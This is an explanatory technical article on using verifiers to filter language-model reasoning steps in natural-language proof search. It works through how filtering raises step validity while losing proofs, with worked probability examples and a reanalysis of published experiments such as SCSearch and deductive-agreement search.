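# Verifier filtering of language-model reasoning steps: validity gained and proofs lost

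## How language models build proofs step by step, and what a filter changes

A proof in ordinary language is a chain of small inferences from assumed statements to a goal, the statement someone wants to establish. In the early 2020s, several research groups built systems that use language models to write such proofs one inference at a time. The model proposes a conclusion from two or three statements, a search procedure decides which statements to combine next, and the loop runs until some conclusion amounts to the goal or the search budget runs out. The model sometimes proposes a conclusion that does not follow. One remedy is to put a filter between the model and the search. The filter uses a verifier to score every proposed step and discards any step whose score falls below a threshold. The steps that pass a decent filter are valid more often than the steps that went in, but there are fewer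 of them. If a proof needed one of the discarded steps, the search may never find that proof.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, argues that final answers alone cannot show whether a system reliably builds correct intermediate steps or exploits shortcuts. The steps matter even more in proofs, because a proof with an invalid step does not establish its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

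### A small proof, and a broken one

Take three premises, a premise being a statement that the proof may use without deriving it:

- Eruptions produce ash clouds.
- Ash clouds block sunlight.
- Plants die without sunlight.

The goal is "Eruptions can cause plants to die." The first two premises yield an intermediate statement, "Eruptions block sunlight," which combines with the third premise to yield the goal. Each inference is a step, made up of input statements and the conclusion drawn from them. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) draw proofs of this kind as trees, with the premises as leaves, the derived statements as internal nodes and the goal at the root. The volcano example is adapted from one of theirs. They count a step as valid if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer" from the inputs. This standard is looser than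 logic, so the final step counts as valid even though the ash might thin out before any plant dies.

Suppose the model combines "Eruptions produce ash clouds" with "Plants die without sunlight" and concludes "Plants die under ash clouds." The conclusion sounds right and may well be true, but the step is invalid because neither input connects ash with light. If the search then combines this conclusion with "Eruptions produce ash clouds," it reaches the goal by a valid inference. The proof as a whole is still invalid because it relies on the earlier step.

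In this example, an available premise could have filled the gap, but often there is none. Dalvi and colleagues describe a model that had to explain why a person cannot see someone in a dark room. The model reasoned that because one person is in the room and another is looking into it, the person outside can see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to support.

Errors of this kind carry over into later steps. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that had acquired the false statement "Grass and a cow are both a kind of plant." Combined with the fact that plants are living things, it produced "Grass and a cow are both living things." That inference is valid and its conclusion is true, but any proof that contains it is unsound because one of its premises is false. A verifier that examines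 one step at a time cannot detect the problem here, so it has to catch the false statement where it first arises. Longer proofs have more steps at which a false statement can enter.

### Two collections of proofs

Most of the early experiments used EntailmentBank, a dataset that Dalvi and colleagues built. It holds 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, and each tree explains the answer to a grade-school multiple-choice science question. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, spending about twenty minutes on each question, and a different person reviewed the individual steps. The trees average 3.2 steps. Half have only one or two, and the longest has 17. In the harder versions of the task, the system also receives distractors, which are true statements that don't belong in the proof.

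Many steps in school-science proofs are nearly empty. Sprague and colleagues complain of premises like "Green is a color," which a model can skip without harm, so they wrote a second dataset, Everyday Norms: Why Not?, with 100 trees about whether an action is acceptable in a described situation. The premises mix facts about the situation with general norms (taking a neighbour's property without asking is stealing; stealing is wrong). Every step has exactly two inputs, and the trees run slightly longer than EntailmentBank's. The sample is small, and two of the paper's own authors wrote it, but it tests whether a system trained on science questions works on other subjects.

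### Searching for a proof

Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, describe a system called SCSearch that shows the machinery in its plainest form. It runs as follows:

1. The program puts every pair of premises into a queue.
2. A heuristic, here a small trained model that scores how promising a pair looks, picks the best pair and takes it out.
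3. The step model, a language model trained on single inferences, reads the two statements and writes a conclusion.
4. If the conclusion is new, an entailment model compares it with the goal. If it entails the goal, the search ends with a proof. If not, the program pairs the new statement with every premise and every earlier conclusion, adds these pairs to the queue and goes back to the second stage.

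The loop runs for at most 20 rounds. With 25 premises, the queue starts with 300 possible pairs and grows, so reaching the goal depends largely on which pairs the program chooses. When it took pairs in order of arrival, it reached 33.5% of the true goals in problems without distractors and 5.3% in problems with them. The full system, whose heuristic takes the goal into account, reached 48.8% without distractors and 52.9% with them.

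The step model, by contrast, is deliberately never given the goal, because a model that sees the goal while writing tends to move its conclusions closer to the goal whether or not the inputs support them. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example. The goal was that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The inputs stated that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. The model concluded that the next new moon will come 28 days after June 2. No input mentions June, so the date can only have come from the goal.

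Yang and colleagues point out that when the goal is hidden, the model produces many conclusions that are valid but don't help complete the proof. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, treats a step's utility, meaning whether it helps to reach the right answer, as separate from its validity. In SCSearch, the heuristic has to steer the search toward useful steps. Even when the goal is hidden, the step model can still make invalid inferences, because it may combine two statements that have little to do with each other. From "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and a statement that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly," it concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly.

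### Writing the whole tree at once

The older method uses no search. Dalvi and colleagues trained a model to read the premises and the goal, then write the entire proof tree, including intermediate statements, as one string of text. This is simple and fast, but the model can easily copy from the goal, and it can write that it has derived the goal when it has not.

Bostrom and colleagues trained a one-pass model of this type for comparison with SCSearch. One version first had to declare whether the goal was provable. On problems without distractors, the chance that it scored a random true goal above a random false one was 0.97, against 0.91 for SCSearch. Another version was trained only on correct trees, and the researchers scored goals by its confidence in the trees it wrote. The same figure was then only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so it wrote trees for false goals about as confidently as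 for true ones. A one-pass model can therefore judge correctly whether a goal is provable while writing a tree that has little to do with that judgment.

To assess the quality of individual steps, Bostrom and colleagues drew 100 steps from each of three systems, on problems with distractors and true goals. They shuffled the steps and had three annotators, who did not know which system had written each one, mark whether its conclusion could be inferred from its inputs with minimal outside knowledge. The annotators' agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

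| System | Step validity |
|---|---|
| SCSearch | 82.3% |
| SCSearch without its extra training data | 74.0% |
| One-pass model | 65.0% |

The full SCSearch leads the one-pass model by 17 points, but its step model was also trained on roughly 120,000 additional inferences derived from Wikipedia, which the one-pass model never received. Without this data, the search leads by nine points, which could be due to chance, since each system's figure is based on a hundred steps and has a sampling error of four or five points. The 17-point lead is much harder to attribute to chance, but it is evidence for search and the extra data combined, not for search alone.

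All of this is early work on models of about 3 billion parameters, which were far behind the leading models by late 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the model Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof's 17 million lines of machine-checkable code as correct.

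### Where the filter goes

SCSearch has no step filter. It discards conclusions it has already generated and adds all others to the pool, whether or not they are valid. A filter would sit between the third and fourth stages of the loop. The verifier would score each step the step model proposes, and only conclusions with a high enough score could form new pairs. Sprague and colleagues built a system along these lines. It works forwards from the premises and also backwards from the goal, guessing missing premises. One of its checks, deductive agreement, combines a guessed premise with the other input and tests whether they produce the original conclusion.

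This filter differs from the entailment model that SCSearch already has, although both emit a score and need a threshold. The filter checks whether a conclusion follows from its inputs, while the entailment model checks whether a conclusion amounts to the goal, however the system reached it. In the volcano example, "Plants die under ash clouds" should fail the filter's check, but a later statement built on it can pass the goal check with a top score.

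The goal check also makes mistakes. In SCSearch, it rejected "Sugar is soluble in water" as proof that sugar cubes will dissolve in water, but accepted a statement that *a* new moon will occur on June 30 as proof that *the next* one will. The first kind of mistake misses a finished proof and the second counts an unfinished one, and neither has any bearing on whether the steps were valid. When a system reports fewer proofs after a change, the threshold that moved may therefore be the step filter's or the goal check's.

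### Three things called recall

In machine learning, recall usually means the share of good items that a classifier keeps, which for a filter is the share of valid steps. Sprague and colleagues, however, use "recall" for the share of problems in which their system recovers a missing premise, and "P Recall" for the share of the original premises that appear in a proof. These quantities have different denominators, so they need different names.

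| Quantity | Out of | The share that |
|---|---|---|
| Step validity | steps that the filter accepts | are valid |
| Valid-step acceptance rate | valid steps that the model proposes | the filter accepts |
| False acceptance rate | invalid steps that the model proposes | the filter accepts |
| Coverage | test problems | get at least one successful proof |
| Premise use | premises given for a problem | appear in a found proof |

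Suppose the step model proposes 100 steps, of which 70 are valid, and the filter accepts 60, of which 56 are valid. Filtering raises step validity from 70% to 93%. The filter accepts 56 of the 70 valid steps, a valid-step acceptance rate of 80%, and 4 of the 30 invalid steps, a false acceptance rate of about 13%.

Coverage can't be calculated from these numbers alone. If "Eruptions block sunlight" is among the 14 valid steps that the filter discarded, the search may still complete the volcano proof by another route. It can infer that ash clouds can kill plants, because ash clouds block sunlight and plants die without it, and then combine this with the fact that eruptions produce ash clouds. If the filter blocks that route too, the problem counts as a failure. Sprague and colleagues note that heavy filtering can remove the one precisely worded statement that a proof needs. A filter could in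 principle raise coverage, because discarded statements form no new pairs and so leave more of the search's 20 rounds for useful combinations, but it usually lowers coverage.

The following three papers define a successful proof differently, so their coverage figures cannot be compared. Dalvi and colleagues compared their model's trees with the annotators' own and found about 36% entirely correct on the easiest task. When people rated a sample of 50 trees, the figure was 58%, because the same premises often allow more than one valid tree. Bostrom and colleagues counted goals that passed the entailment model, and Sprague and colleagues counted withheld premises that the search regenerated.

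In Sprague and colleagues' experiment, the system found fewer proofs with the filter on, but those it found used more of the premises. The volcano example shows how premise use can rise while coverage falls. The faulty proof, which goes through "Plants die under ash clouds," uses two of the three premises, while the sound proof needs all three. A filter that rejects the faulty step removes the two-premise proof. If the search also finds the sound proof, premise use for that problem rises from two thirds to one. If it does not, the problem drops out of the average and counts only as a loss of coverage. Part of any rise in premise use may therefore be selection, because the average covers only the problems the system can still solve.

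## What probability predicts about filtering steps

Three numbers are enough to predict what a filter does to a single step. Let p be the share of proposed steps that are valid, r the valid-step acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Of all the steps the model proposes, a share pr is valid and passes the filter, and a share (1 − p)f is invalid and passes anyway. Step validity after filtering is therefore

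pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The relation is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a step is valid are p/(1 − p), and the filter multiplies them by r/f. In the earlier example of 100 proposed steps, r was 80% and f was about 13%, so r/f was 6. Filtering therefore raised the odds from 70/30, or about 2.3, to 56/4, or 14.

A filter raises validity only if it accepts valid steps at a higher rate (r) than invalid ones (f). Halving f raises validity as much as doubling r. Once r is above 50%, it cannot double, so a large gain has to come from lowering f, but a threshold strict enough to do that normally lowers r as well.

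The better the step model, and so the higher p is, the larger the share of valid steps among those a filter discards. Suppose a strict filter accepts 60% of valid steps and 10% of invalid ones (r = 0.6, f = 0.1). If 40% of the proposed steps are valid, 23% of the steps it discards are valid. If 82% are valid, which is about the rate annotators found for SCSearch, that figure rises to 67%.

### Errors and losses over several steps

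Suppose that whether one step of a proof is valid, or passes the filter, does not depend on the other steps. If v is the fraction of accepted steps that are valid, a proof built from n accepted steps is free of error with probability vⁿ. If r is the probability that a valid step passes the filter, all the steps of a valid n-step proof pass with probability rⁿ. Both probabilities fall as proofs get longer, and a stricter filter raises the first but lowers the second. The table gives the results for four-step proofs when 40% of the model's proposed steps are valid.

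| Filter | Step validity | Proofs from accepted steps that are error-free | Valid proofs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 3% | 100% |
| Lax (r = 0.95, f = 0.5) | 56% | 10% | 81% |
| Strict (r = 0.6, f = 0.1) | 80% | 41% | 13% |

The strict filter makes finished proofs four times as likely to be sound as the lax filter does, but it blocks most of the sound proofs the model could have written. At eight steps, the share of its finished proofs that are sound falls to 17%, and the share of possible sound proofs that survive falls to 2%. Sprague and colleagues' filter also lost proofs.

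Bostrom and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many of SCSearch's trees contain no invalid step. They had annotators' verdicts only on single steps, so they raised step validity to the power of each tree's size and averaged over the trees. About 58% of trees should be fully valid at 82% step validity, and about 35% at the one-pass model's 65%. The estimates are this high because many of the trees are short. At 82% step validity, a single-step tree has an 82% chance of being fully valid, while a tree of 17 steps, the longest in EntailmentBank, would have about a 3% chance.

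The 58% was calculated rather than counted, and it depends on how errors are spread across trees. For example, 100 trees of four steps each have 82% validity if 72 of the 400 steps are invalid. If the errors are independent, about 45 trees are error-free. If each error is in a different tree, only 28 are. If all the steps in 18 trees are invalid, the other 82 trees are error-free.

SCSearch's errors cluster to some extent. The step model combined the garbled statement "Offspring will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees" with a second premise about scars and concluded that parents will inherit a scar on both knees. Bostrom and colleagues report that mistakes of this type are uncommon unless a premise is already bad. Such clustering would put the true share of clean trees above 58%, and they describe their assumption as conservative. Sampling error matters about as much, since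 an error of four points in the 82% moves the estimate for whole trees by seven or eight points.

### Sampling each step again

The survival column assumes that the model proposes each step once. A real search can ask again. If the model draws ten independent samples for a step, the chance that at least one is both valid and accepted is

1 − (1 − pr)¹⁰

For the strict filter, pr is 0.24, so the chance is about 94% per step and 77% for a chain of four. The lax filter reaches 97% for the chain, and the strict filter would match that with eighteen samples per step. More computation thus seems able to make up for a low acceptance rate.

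The 77%, however, is the chance that the accepted candidates include a sound chain, which the search still has to find. With ten samples per step, the strict filter accepts an average of three candidates per step. These combine into 81 possible chains, of which about 33 are sound. The lax filter leaves about 2,100 chains, of which about 210 are sound.

A system that takes the first accepted candidate at every step does much worse than 77%. With the strict filter, it ends with a sound proof about 37% of the time and an unsound one about 53% of the time, and otherwise runs out of samples. More samples reduce the number of unfinished proofs because they can make up for valid steps that the filter rejected. They cannot raise the share of sound proofs above 41%, the figure in the table, because the filter still accepts some invalid steps.

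The benefit of resampling depends on the verifier's decisions being independent across samples. An acceptance rate of 60% can mean that every valid step has a 60% chance on each try, or that the verifier always accepts 60% of the kinds of valid step and never accepts the rest. Suppose it rejects every inference that relies on an unstated everyday fact. A proof that needs such an inference will then fail on the tenth sample for the same reason as on the first. If each of four steps has a 40% chance of being a kind that the verifier never accepts, only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the chains can get through, however many samples are drawn.

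Actual verifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. A deterministic verifier always gives the same wording the same score, so another sample helps only if the model words the conclusion differently or takes another route to the goal. If r varies between steps, resampling is less effective than the formula predicts for the same average r, because extra samples add little where acceptance is already likely and cannot make up for steps where it is close to zero. The same is true of variation in p, the proposal probability, which may average 40% but be nearly zero at the one step where a proof is hard.

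### Why false acceptances put a ceiling on resampling

The 41% ceiling in the example is an instance of a more general limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate complete answers until one passes a verifier. The filter formula gives the probability that an accepted answer is correct, with p now the share of complete answers that are correct. On any given problem, drawing more samples raises the chance that an answer passes but does not change the probability that a passing answer is correct.

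The experiments used short computer programs. The verifier was the set of unit tests that comes with HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and a far larger set, HumanEval+, showed which of the passing programs were really correct. Weaker models' programs passed the small set but failed the large one more often than stronger models' programs did. For several of the weaker models, programs that passed the small set were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and even unlimited attempts could not have closed that gap.

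More sampling can even lower accuracy, because problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to one system, Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. By the filter formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

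A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. One rejection raises the probability of a hard task from 42% to 83%, and a second to 97%. By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this probability model is to stop after two attempts, even ignoring the compute used. In experiments with real samples, when a wrong program was counted as four times as harmful as a right one was valuable, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

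These measurements are dated, since the models are from 2024 and earlier. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model whose verifier has a false acceptance rate f above zero. With a formal proof checker, f is zero and there is no ceiling.

The study has little bearing on how many proofs filtering loses. Its verifier never rejected a correct program, because the researchers excluded 14 HumanEval+ tasks on which the small test set failed programs that the large set passed. They report that including these tasks made no significant difference. They note that a verifier could reject every correct solution to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. They also judged whole programs, whereas a proof assembled from filtered steps has a ceiling of vⁿ, which falls with each added step.

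### Small scoring errors and the value of backtracking

The verifier considered so far either accepts or rejects each step. Many verifiers instead produce a graded score, which a search can use to favour some continuations without forbidding the others. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when such scores are slightly wrong. When the finished answer is marked pass or fail, the ideal score for an unfinished answer is the probability that the language model will complete it correctly. This differs from step validity, since a valid step scores low if the model is unlikely to reach a correct answer from it.

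The basic procedure builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece with probability proportional to the model's own probability times the verifier's score. With ideal scores, it produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the model would. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy problem to show that small errors in the scores can change this result. The model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The scores are exact except that the verifier overrates any partial string that ends in a.

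If it overrates them by 10%, the procedure picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters the bias is hard to notice, because it adds only 2.4 *a*'s to an expected 50 and chance variation is about twice as large. Over 10,000 letters it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations. In general, the distance between the actual and intended distributions grows at least in proportion to the scoring error times the square root of the length, until the distance nears its maximum.

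The procedure never picks a c, so these strings are all correct, but they are less varied than they should be. In at least half of all correct strings, a makes up no more than half of the letters, yet at 10,000 letters each of those strings turns up less than 6% as often as it should. Similarly, if a verifier slightly underrates one kind of inference, long proofs that rely on it become rare, even though the verifier never forbids a step.

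In a second toy problem, each unfinished answer gets the score it had one step earlier. This score doesn't help in choosing the current piece, so the procedure picks at random. The score does show whether the previous piece was a good choice, but a procedure that only moves forward cannot use that information.

The damage also has an upper limit. If every score is within a factor κ of the ideal, the distance from the intended distribution is at most n√(2 ln κ) for an answer of n pieces, where 1 is the largest possible distance. This guarantee is weak because even if every score is within 1% of the ideal, the limit exceeds 1 for answers of eight or more pieces and so rules nothing out. The factor n drops out if the scores are consistent with each other, meaning that the score of each unfinished answer equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training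 a verifier by ordinary regression does not ensure this consistency.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is VGB, an algorithm that lets the search go back. Half of the time the search stays put, for technical reasons. Otherwise it either adds a piece, with the same weights as before, or deletes the last one, with a weight equal to the current score. If the verifier overrates an unfinished answer, the search enters it too often, but the weight on stepping back out is too large by the same factor, so the two errors cancel in the long run. That leaves only the final score on complete answers, which the main theorem assumes is exact.

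If that assumption holds and every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal, VGB can get as close as desired to the intended distribution. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of the answer's length and with (1 + ε)⁴. The search may stop at an unfinished answer, so it may need a number of restarts proportional to the length, which makes the total number of moves roughly cubic in the length. A known modification reduces the total to quadratic.

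The theorem does not cover the case that matters most for a step filter, which is when the filter wrongly rejects a valid step. Rejection in effect gives the step a score of zero, and zero is not within any finite factor of a positive number. Backtracking therefore repairs scores that are somewhat too low or too high, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will recover a proof when the verifier has rejected a step the proof needs.

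A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over correct answers, though a zero on a possible correct path still counts as an infinite error. Its weaker guarantee is that most correct answers keep a reasonable share of their intended probability, so a number of samples proportional to the length will tend to include them. However, the bound on the running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

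Another construction by Rohatgi and colleagues shows that small absolute error is not enough either. Suppose that exactly one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and that the verifier scores every string zero until it is past the halfway point. Even the correct first half, if completed at random, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the zeros have almost no absolute error. But they give the search no help in choosing among about a million possible first halves. Standard guarantees for trained verifiers limit this absolute error. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training achieves the proportional accuracy that their theorems need.

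A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates can fail even when its scores are exact. Suppose that strings starting with 1 always earn a tiny reward, while strings starting with 0 earn a full reward only in the rare case that their second half is all zeros. The average reward can then be twice as high for strings starting with 1. Unless the search keeps exponentially many candidates, it drops every string starting with 0 before reaching the second half. Sampling in proportion to the scores would have kept some strings starting with 0.

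The experiments support the theory on small tasks. With trained verifiers, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than the forward-only procedure on the three-letter problem, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the right mix of lengths more closely and did about equally well on two other measures. The improvements mostly required extra computation, and none of the tasks involved proofs.

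### Learning a verifier that makes two kinds of mistake

All of these results take the verifier as given. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study how a verifier can learn to judge steps. They count wrong acceptances (soundness mistakes) separately from wrong rejections (completeness mistakes) because a system may build on a wrongly accepted step, but after a wrong rejection it can often ask the generator to try again.

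In their setting, the learner sees chains of reasoning one at a time and predicts where the first faulty step is in each, if there is one. An expert then reveals the answer. The learner starts with a finite collection of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with the expert. If both kinds of mistake count the same, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Every mistake the learner makes then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes.

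A learner that must never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only the one candidate that rejected the step, and in the worst case the learner makes 1,023 mistakes, all wrong rejections. By Balcan and colleagues' general bound, a learner allowed one wrong acceptance can keep its total to at most 44 mistakes, and a learner allowed two can keep it to at most 18. On the collection of candidates that forces 1,023 mistakes, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the total to one.

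The system uses the learned verifier much as described above. It samples candidates for the next step from one or more generators, keeps the first one the verifier accepts, and repeats this for each step. If the verifier rejects every candidate within a set number of tries, the system outputs "I don't know." That number depends on α, the smallest chance that a generator proposes a correct next step after any correct beginning. For a four-step chain, one generator, α = 0.4 and a 1% allowed chance of failure from unlucky sampling, the formula gives 15 tries per step. Without a verifier, such a generator might complete the chain correctly only 2.6% of the time.

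The guarantee keeps the two mistakes apart:

- The probability of an incorrect chain is at most εₛ, the allowance for wrong acceptances.
- The probability of "I don't know" is at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + εₛ + δ. Here γ is the share of problems on which the generators meet the α condition, ε_c is the allowance for wrong rejections and δ is the allowance for bad luck.

No power of n appears because εₛ and ε_c are rates per problem, not per step. Length affects training instead, where the number of questions to the expert grows slightly faster than linearly with length. ε_c includes systematic rejection, which extra tries do not reduce. A verifier that never accepts a faulty step has εₛ = 0 and never lets an incorrect chain through, although it may often answer "I don't know".

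Balcan and colleagues also show that a wrong rejection can do more harm than forcing another try. They construct a generator that almost never produces a particular faulty step until the verifier rejects a correct one. After that, half of its proposals are that faulty step. Records of a perfect verifier at work contain no examples of this, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. They prove that, in this construction, any learner trained on m such records either makes wrong rejections in at least about 5% of runs or makes wrong acceptances at a rate of at least some constant times d/m, where d measures the complexity of the collection of verifiers. Training on the learner's own runs, including its mistakes, reduces wrong acceptances to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while wrong rejections stay at about d/m. The generator is artificial, but it shows that a rejection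 can make the model's next proposals worse, which violates the independence assumption behind resampling.

The theory assumes that the learner's collection of candidates includes a perfect one and that the expert never errs, and its algorithms may be too slow to run. It covers only yes-or-no verdicts and does not cover backtracking. The α condition also requires that every correct beginning can be extended to a complete chain, so a "correct" step must make progress as well as follow from earlier steps. The filters in natural-language proof search check only whether a step follows.

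## The deductive-agreement experiment with the filter on and off

The probability model predicts that a stricter filter produces fewer but sounder proofs. Sprague and colleagues tested this by running the same proof search with and without a set of checks on every step. Their task is harder than ordinary proof search because one premise is missing.

### Recovering a missing premise

If "Plants die without sunlight" is withheld from the volcano proof, the system receives the other two premises and the goal, "Eruptions can cause plants to die." It must infer what else has to be true for the goal to follow, and its answer has to match the withheld premise. Philosophers call this abduction. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, call it relatively underexplored in language models and divide it into two stages, generating candidate explanations and selecting among them.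 A filter on guessed premises is part of the second stage.

Sprague and colleagues evaluated their system on random samples of 100 trees from EntailmentBank and from Everyday Norms. To vary the difficulty, they used both full annotated trees and smaller trees of depth 1 to 4 cut from them. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the goal. A depth-1 tree has a single step with two inputs, so the system receives the goal and one premise and has to supply the other.

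A guess counts as recovering the withheld premise if its automatic score is at least 0.7. The score is the harmonic mean of the guess's word overlap with the premise and the probability, according to SCSearch's entailment model, that the guess entails the premise. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Each guess that reaches 0.7 comes with one derivation of the goal, which counts as a proof.

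A system could always "prove" the goal by guessing the goal itself as the missing premise. Sprague and colleagues found no principled way to forbid this, because it is hard to say what makes a statement basic enough to be a premise. EntailmentBank's premises range from "revolving around means orbiting" to a full description of photosynthesis. The recovery score handles the problem in practice because it requires a match with one particular statement.

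### A search from both ends

The program keeps two queues. The forward queue holds pairs of premises, as in SCSearch, and the backward queue starts with the goal paired with each premise. In every round, the program takes the most promising pair from each queue. The forward step model takes its pair and generates up to 10 conclusions. The backward step model takes a conclusion and one of its inputs, and generates up to 40 candidates for the other input. The backward model gets more samples because several premises, some more general than others, could complete the same inference.

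Both step models are versions of the 3-billion-parameter language model T5, trained on single steps from EntailmentBank. To train the backward model, Sprague and colleagues hid each input of a step in turn, which gave two training examples per step. The forward queue uses SCSearch's goal-aware heuristic. For the backward queue, they trained a second small model to tell real pairs of input and conclusion from mismatched ones.

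New forward conclusions go into both queues, so the backward search can use them. In the volcano problem, the forward search derives "Eruptions block sunlight," and the backward search can then look for what must be added to that statement to reach the goal. New guesses go only into the backward queue, where the program can break them down further. If the forward search could use them too, the system might prove the goal from its own guesses.

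The search runs for a fixed number of rounds, from 2 at depth 1 to 25 on full trees. This number is the same with the filter on and off, so the search gets no extra round when the filter rejects every candidate.

### How the checks work

Deductive agreement tests a guessed premise by running the inference forwards. Suppose the backward model has read the goal and "Eruptions block sunlight" and has produced two guesses, "Plants die without sunlight" and "Plants grow in soil." The check goes as follows:

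1. The forward model reads "Eruptions block sunlight" together with the first guess and writes a conclusion, say "Eruptions can kill plants."
2. A scoring model compares this with the original conclusion, "Eruptions can cause plants to die."
3. If the score is above a threshold, t_d, the guess survives and joins the search. Otherwise the program discards it.

For the second guess, the forward model might write "Eruptions block sunlight from reaching the soil." This is far from the goal, so the guess fails.

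The outcome depends on wording as well as meaning. Sprague and colleagues use the same symbol for the score in this check and for the recovery score. If the formula is also the same, the wording of "Eruptions can kill plants" lowers its score. It has four words, the goal has six, and they share three, which gives a word overlap of 0.6. Even with an entailment probability of 0.95, the harmonic mean is only 0.74. Whether the guess passes then depends on t_d, whose value Sprague and colleagues do not report.

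Abductive agreement is the counterpart for forward steps. The backward model takes the conclusion and one input and regenerates the other input, then repeats this with the inputs swapped. Both results must score above a second threshold, t_a. This can catch errors like the faulty step from the first section, which combined "Eruptions produce ash clouds" with "Plants die without sunlight" to get "Plants die under ash clouds." Given that conclusion and the premise about sunlight, the natural guess for the other input is "Ash clouds block sunlight." The actual input was about eruptions, so the step should fail.

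The filter probably also rejects some valid steps because it requires both inputs to be recoverable. When several premises of different generality would support the same conclusion, the backward model may write one that does not match the original input.

The remaining two checks are simpler. One removes duplicates and conclusions copied from an input, and the other blocks pairs of statements with shared ancestry. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2023) explains the second rule more clearly than the original paper does: if two premises have produced a conclusion, the search may not combine that conclusion with either of them again. Looking further back in the ancestry did not help. The 2022 experiment compares the system with and without validation but reports no runs with single checks, so it cannot show how much of any effect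 is due to deductive agreement.

### Coverage falls by more than half

The table gives the percentage of trees for which the system recovered the missing premise.

| Trees | EntailmentBank, filter off | EntailmentBank, filter on | Everyday Norms, filter off | Everyday Norms, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 76% | 53% | 58% | 30% |
| Depth 2 | 46% | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| Depth 3 | 28% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
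| Depth 4 | 25% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| Full trees | 39% | 14% | 13% | 2% |

On full trees, the drops are 25 and 11 points. With 100 trees per sample, the margins of error are about 12 and 7 points, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

On EntailmentBank, the filter reduces coverage more for deeper trees. Coverage with the filter on is 70% of its unfiltered level at depth 1, 43% at depth 2, 36% at depth 3 and 32% at depth 4. If each valid step had a 70% chance of passing the filter and a proof of depth n needed n such steps, the figures would be 70%, 49%, 34% and 24%. The rough match gives this simple model some support, but the evidence is weak because depth is not the same as the number of steps, and deeper trees get more rounds of search.

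The automatic recovery score also favors the unfiltered system. Three of the authors checked 100 guesses that the score had counted as recoveries, judging whether each matched or entailed the withheld premise. They agreed with the score on 68% of the guesses made with the filter off and 82% of those made with it on, and they agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.74). Applying these rates to full EntailmentBank trees lowers the share solved from 39% to roughly 27% with the filter off and from 14% to roughly 11% with it on, so the filter still loses more than half of the solved trees.

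This correction is crude. The percentages are consistent with 50 guesses from each system, in which case the gap between 68% and 82% could be chance. The judges also looked only at guesses that had passed, so the correction doesn't account for real recoveries that scored too low. In one Everyday Norms problem, the withheld premise was "You should not do something that harms someone else." The system produced "If a person damages someone else, then that person should not have done that," and the entailment model gave it 0.57. In another problem, with the filter on, the system produced "birds that eat nectar eat nectar." This scored 0.72 and so counted as recovering "Some birds eat nectar," although it is true by definition and does not imply that such birds exist.

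### How many trees the averages rest on

Sprague and colleagues also report averages for the proofs found on full trees.

| Average | EntailmentBank, filter off | EntailmentBank, filter on | Everyday Norms, filter off | Everyday Norms, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs per tree | 9.97 | 7.43 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| Steps per proof | 7.74 | 4.11 | 6.38 | 8.12 |
| Agreement score | 50% | 80% | 29% | 83% |
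| Premise use | 66% | 82% | 48% | 79% |

The average number of proofs per tree appears to cover only solved trees, so its modest fall of about a quarter leaves out the trees that went unsolved. Each average matches a whole number of proofs divided by the number of solved trees: 9.97 is 389/39, 7.43 is 104/14, 3.46 is 45/13, and 2.50 is 5/2. The averages for the backward-only version of the system fit its coverage too. Six unrelated averages would all fit this well less than once in 100,000 times, so the coverage figures and the averages almost certainly come from the same runs.

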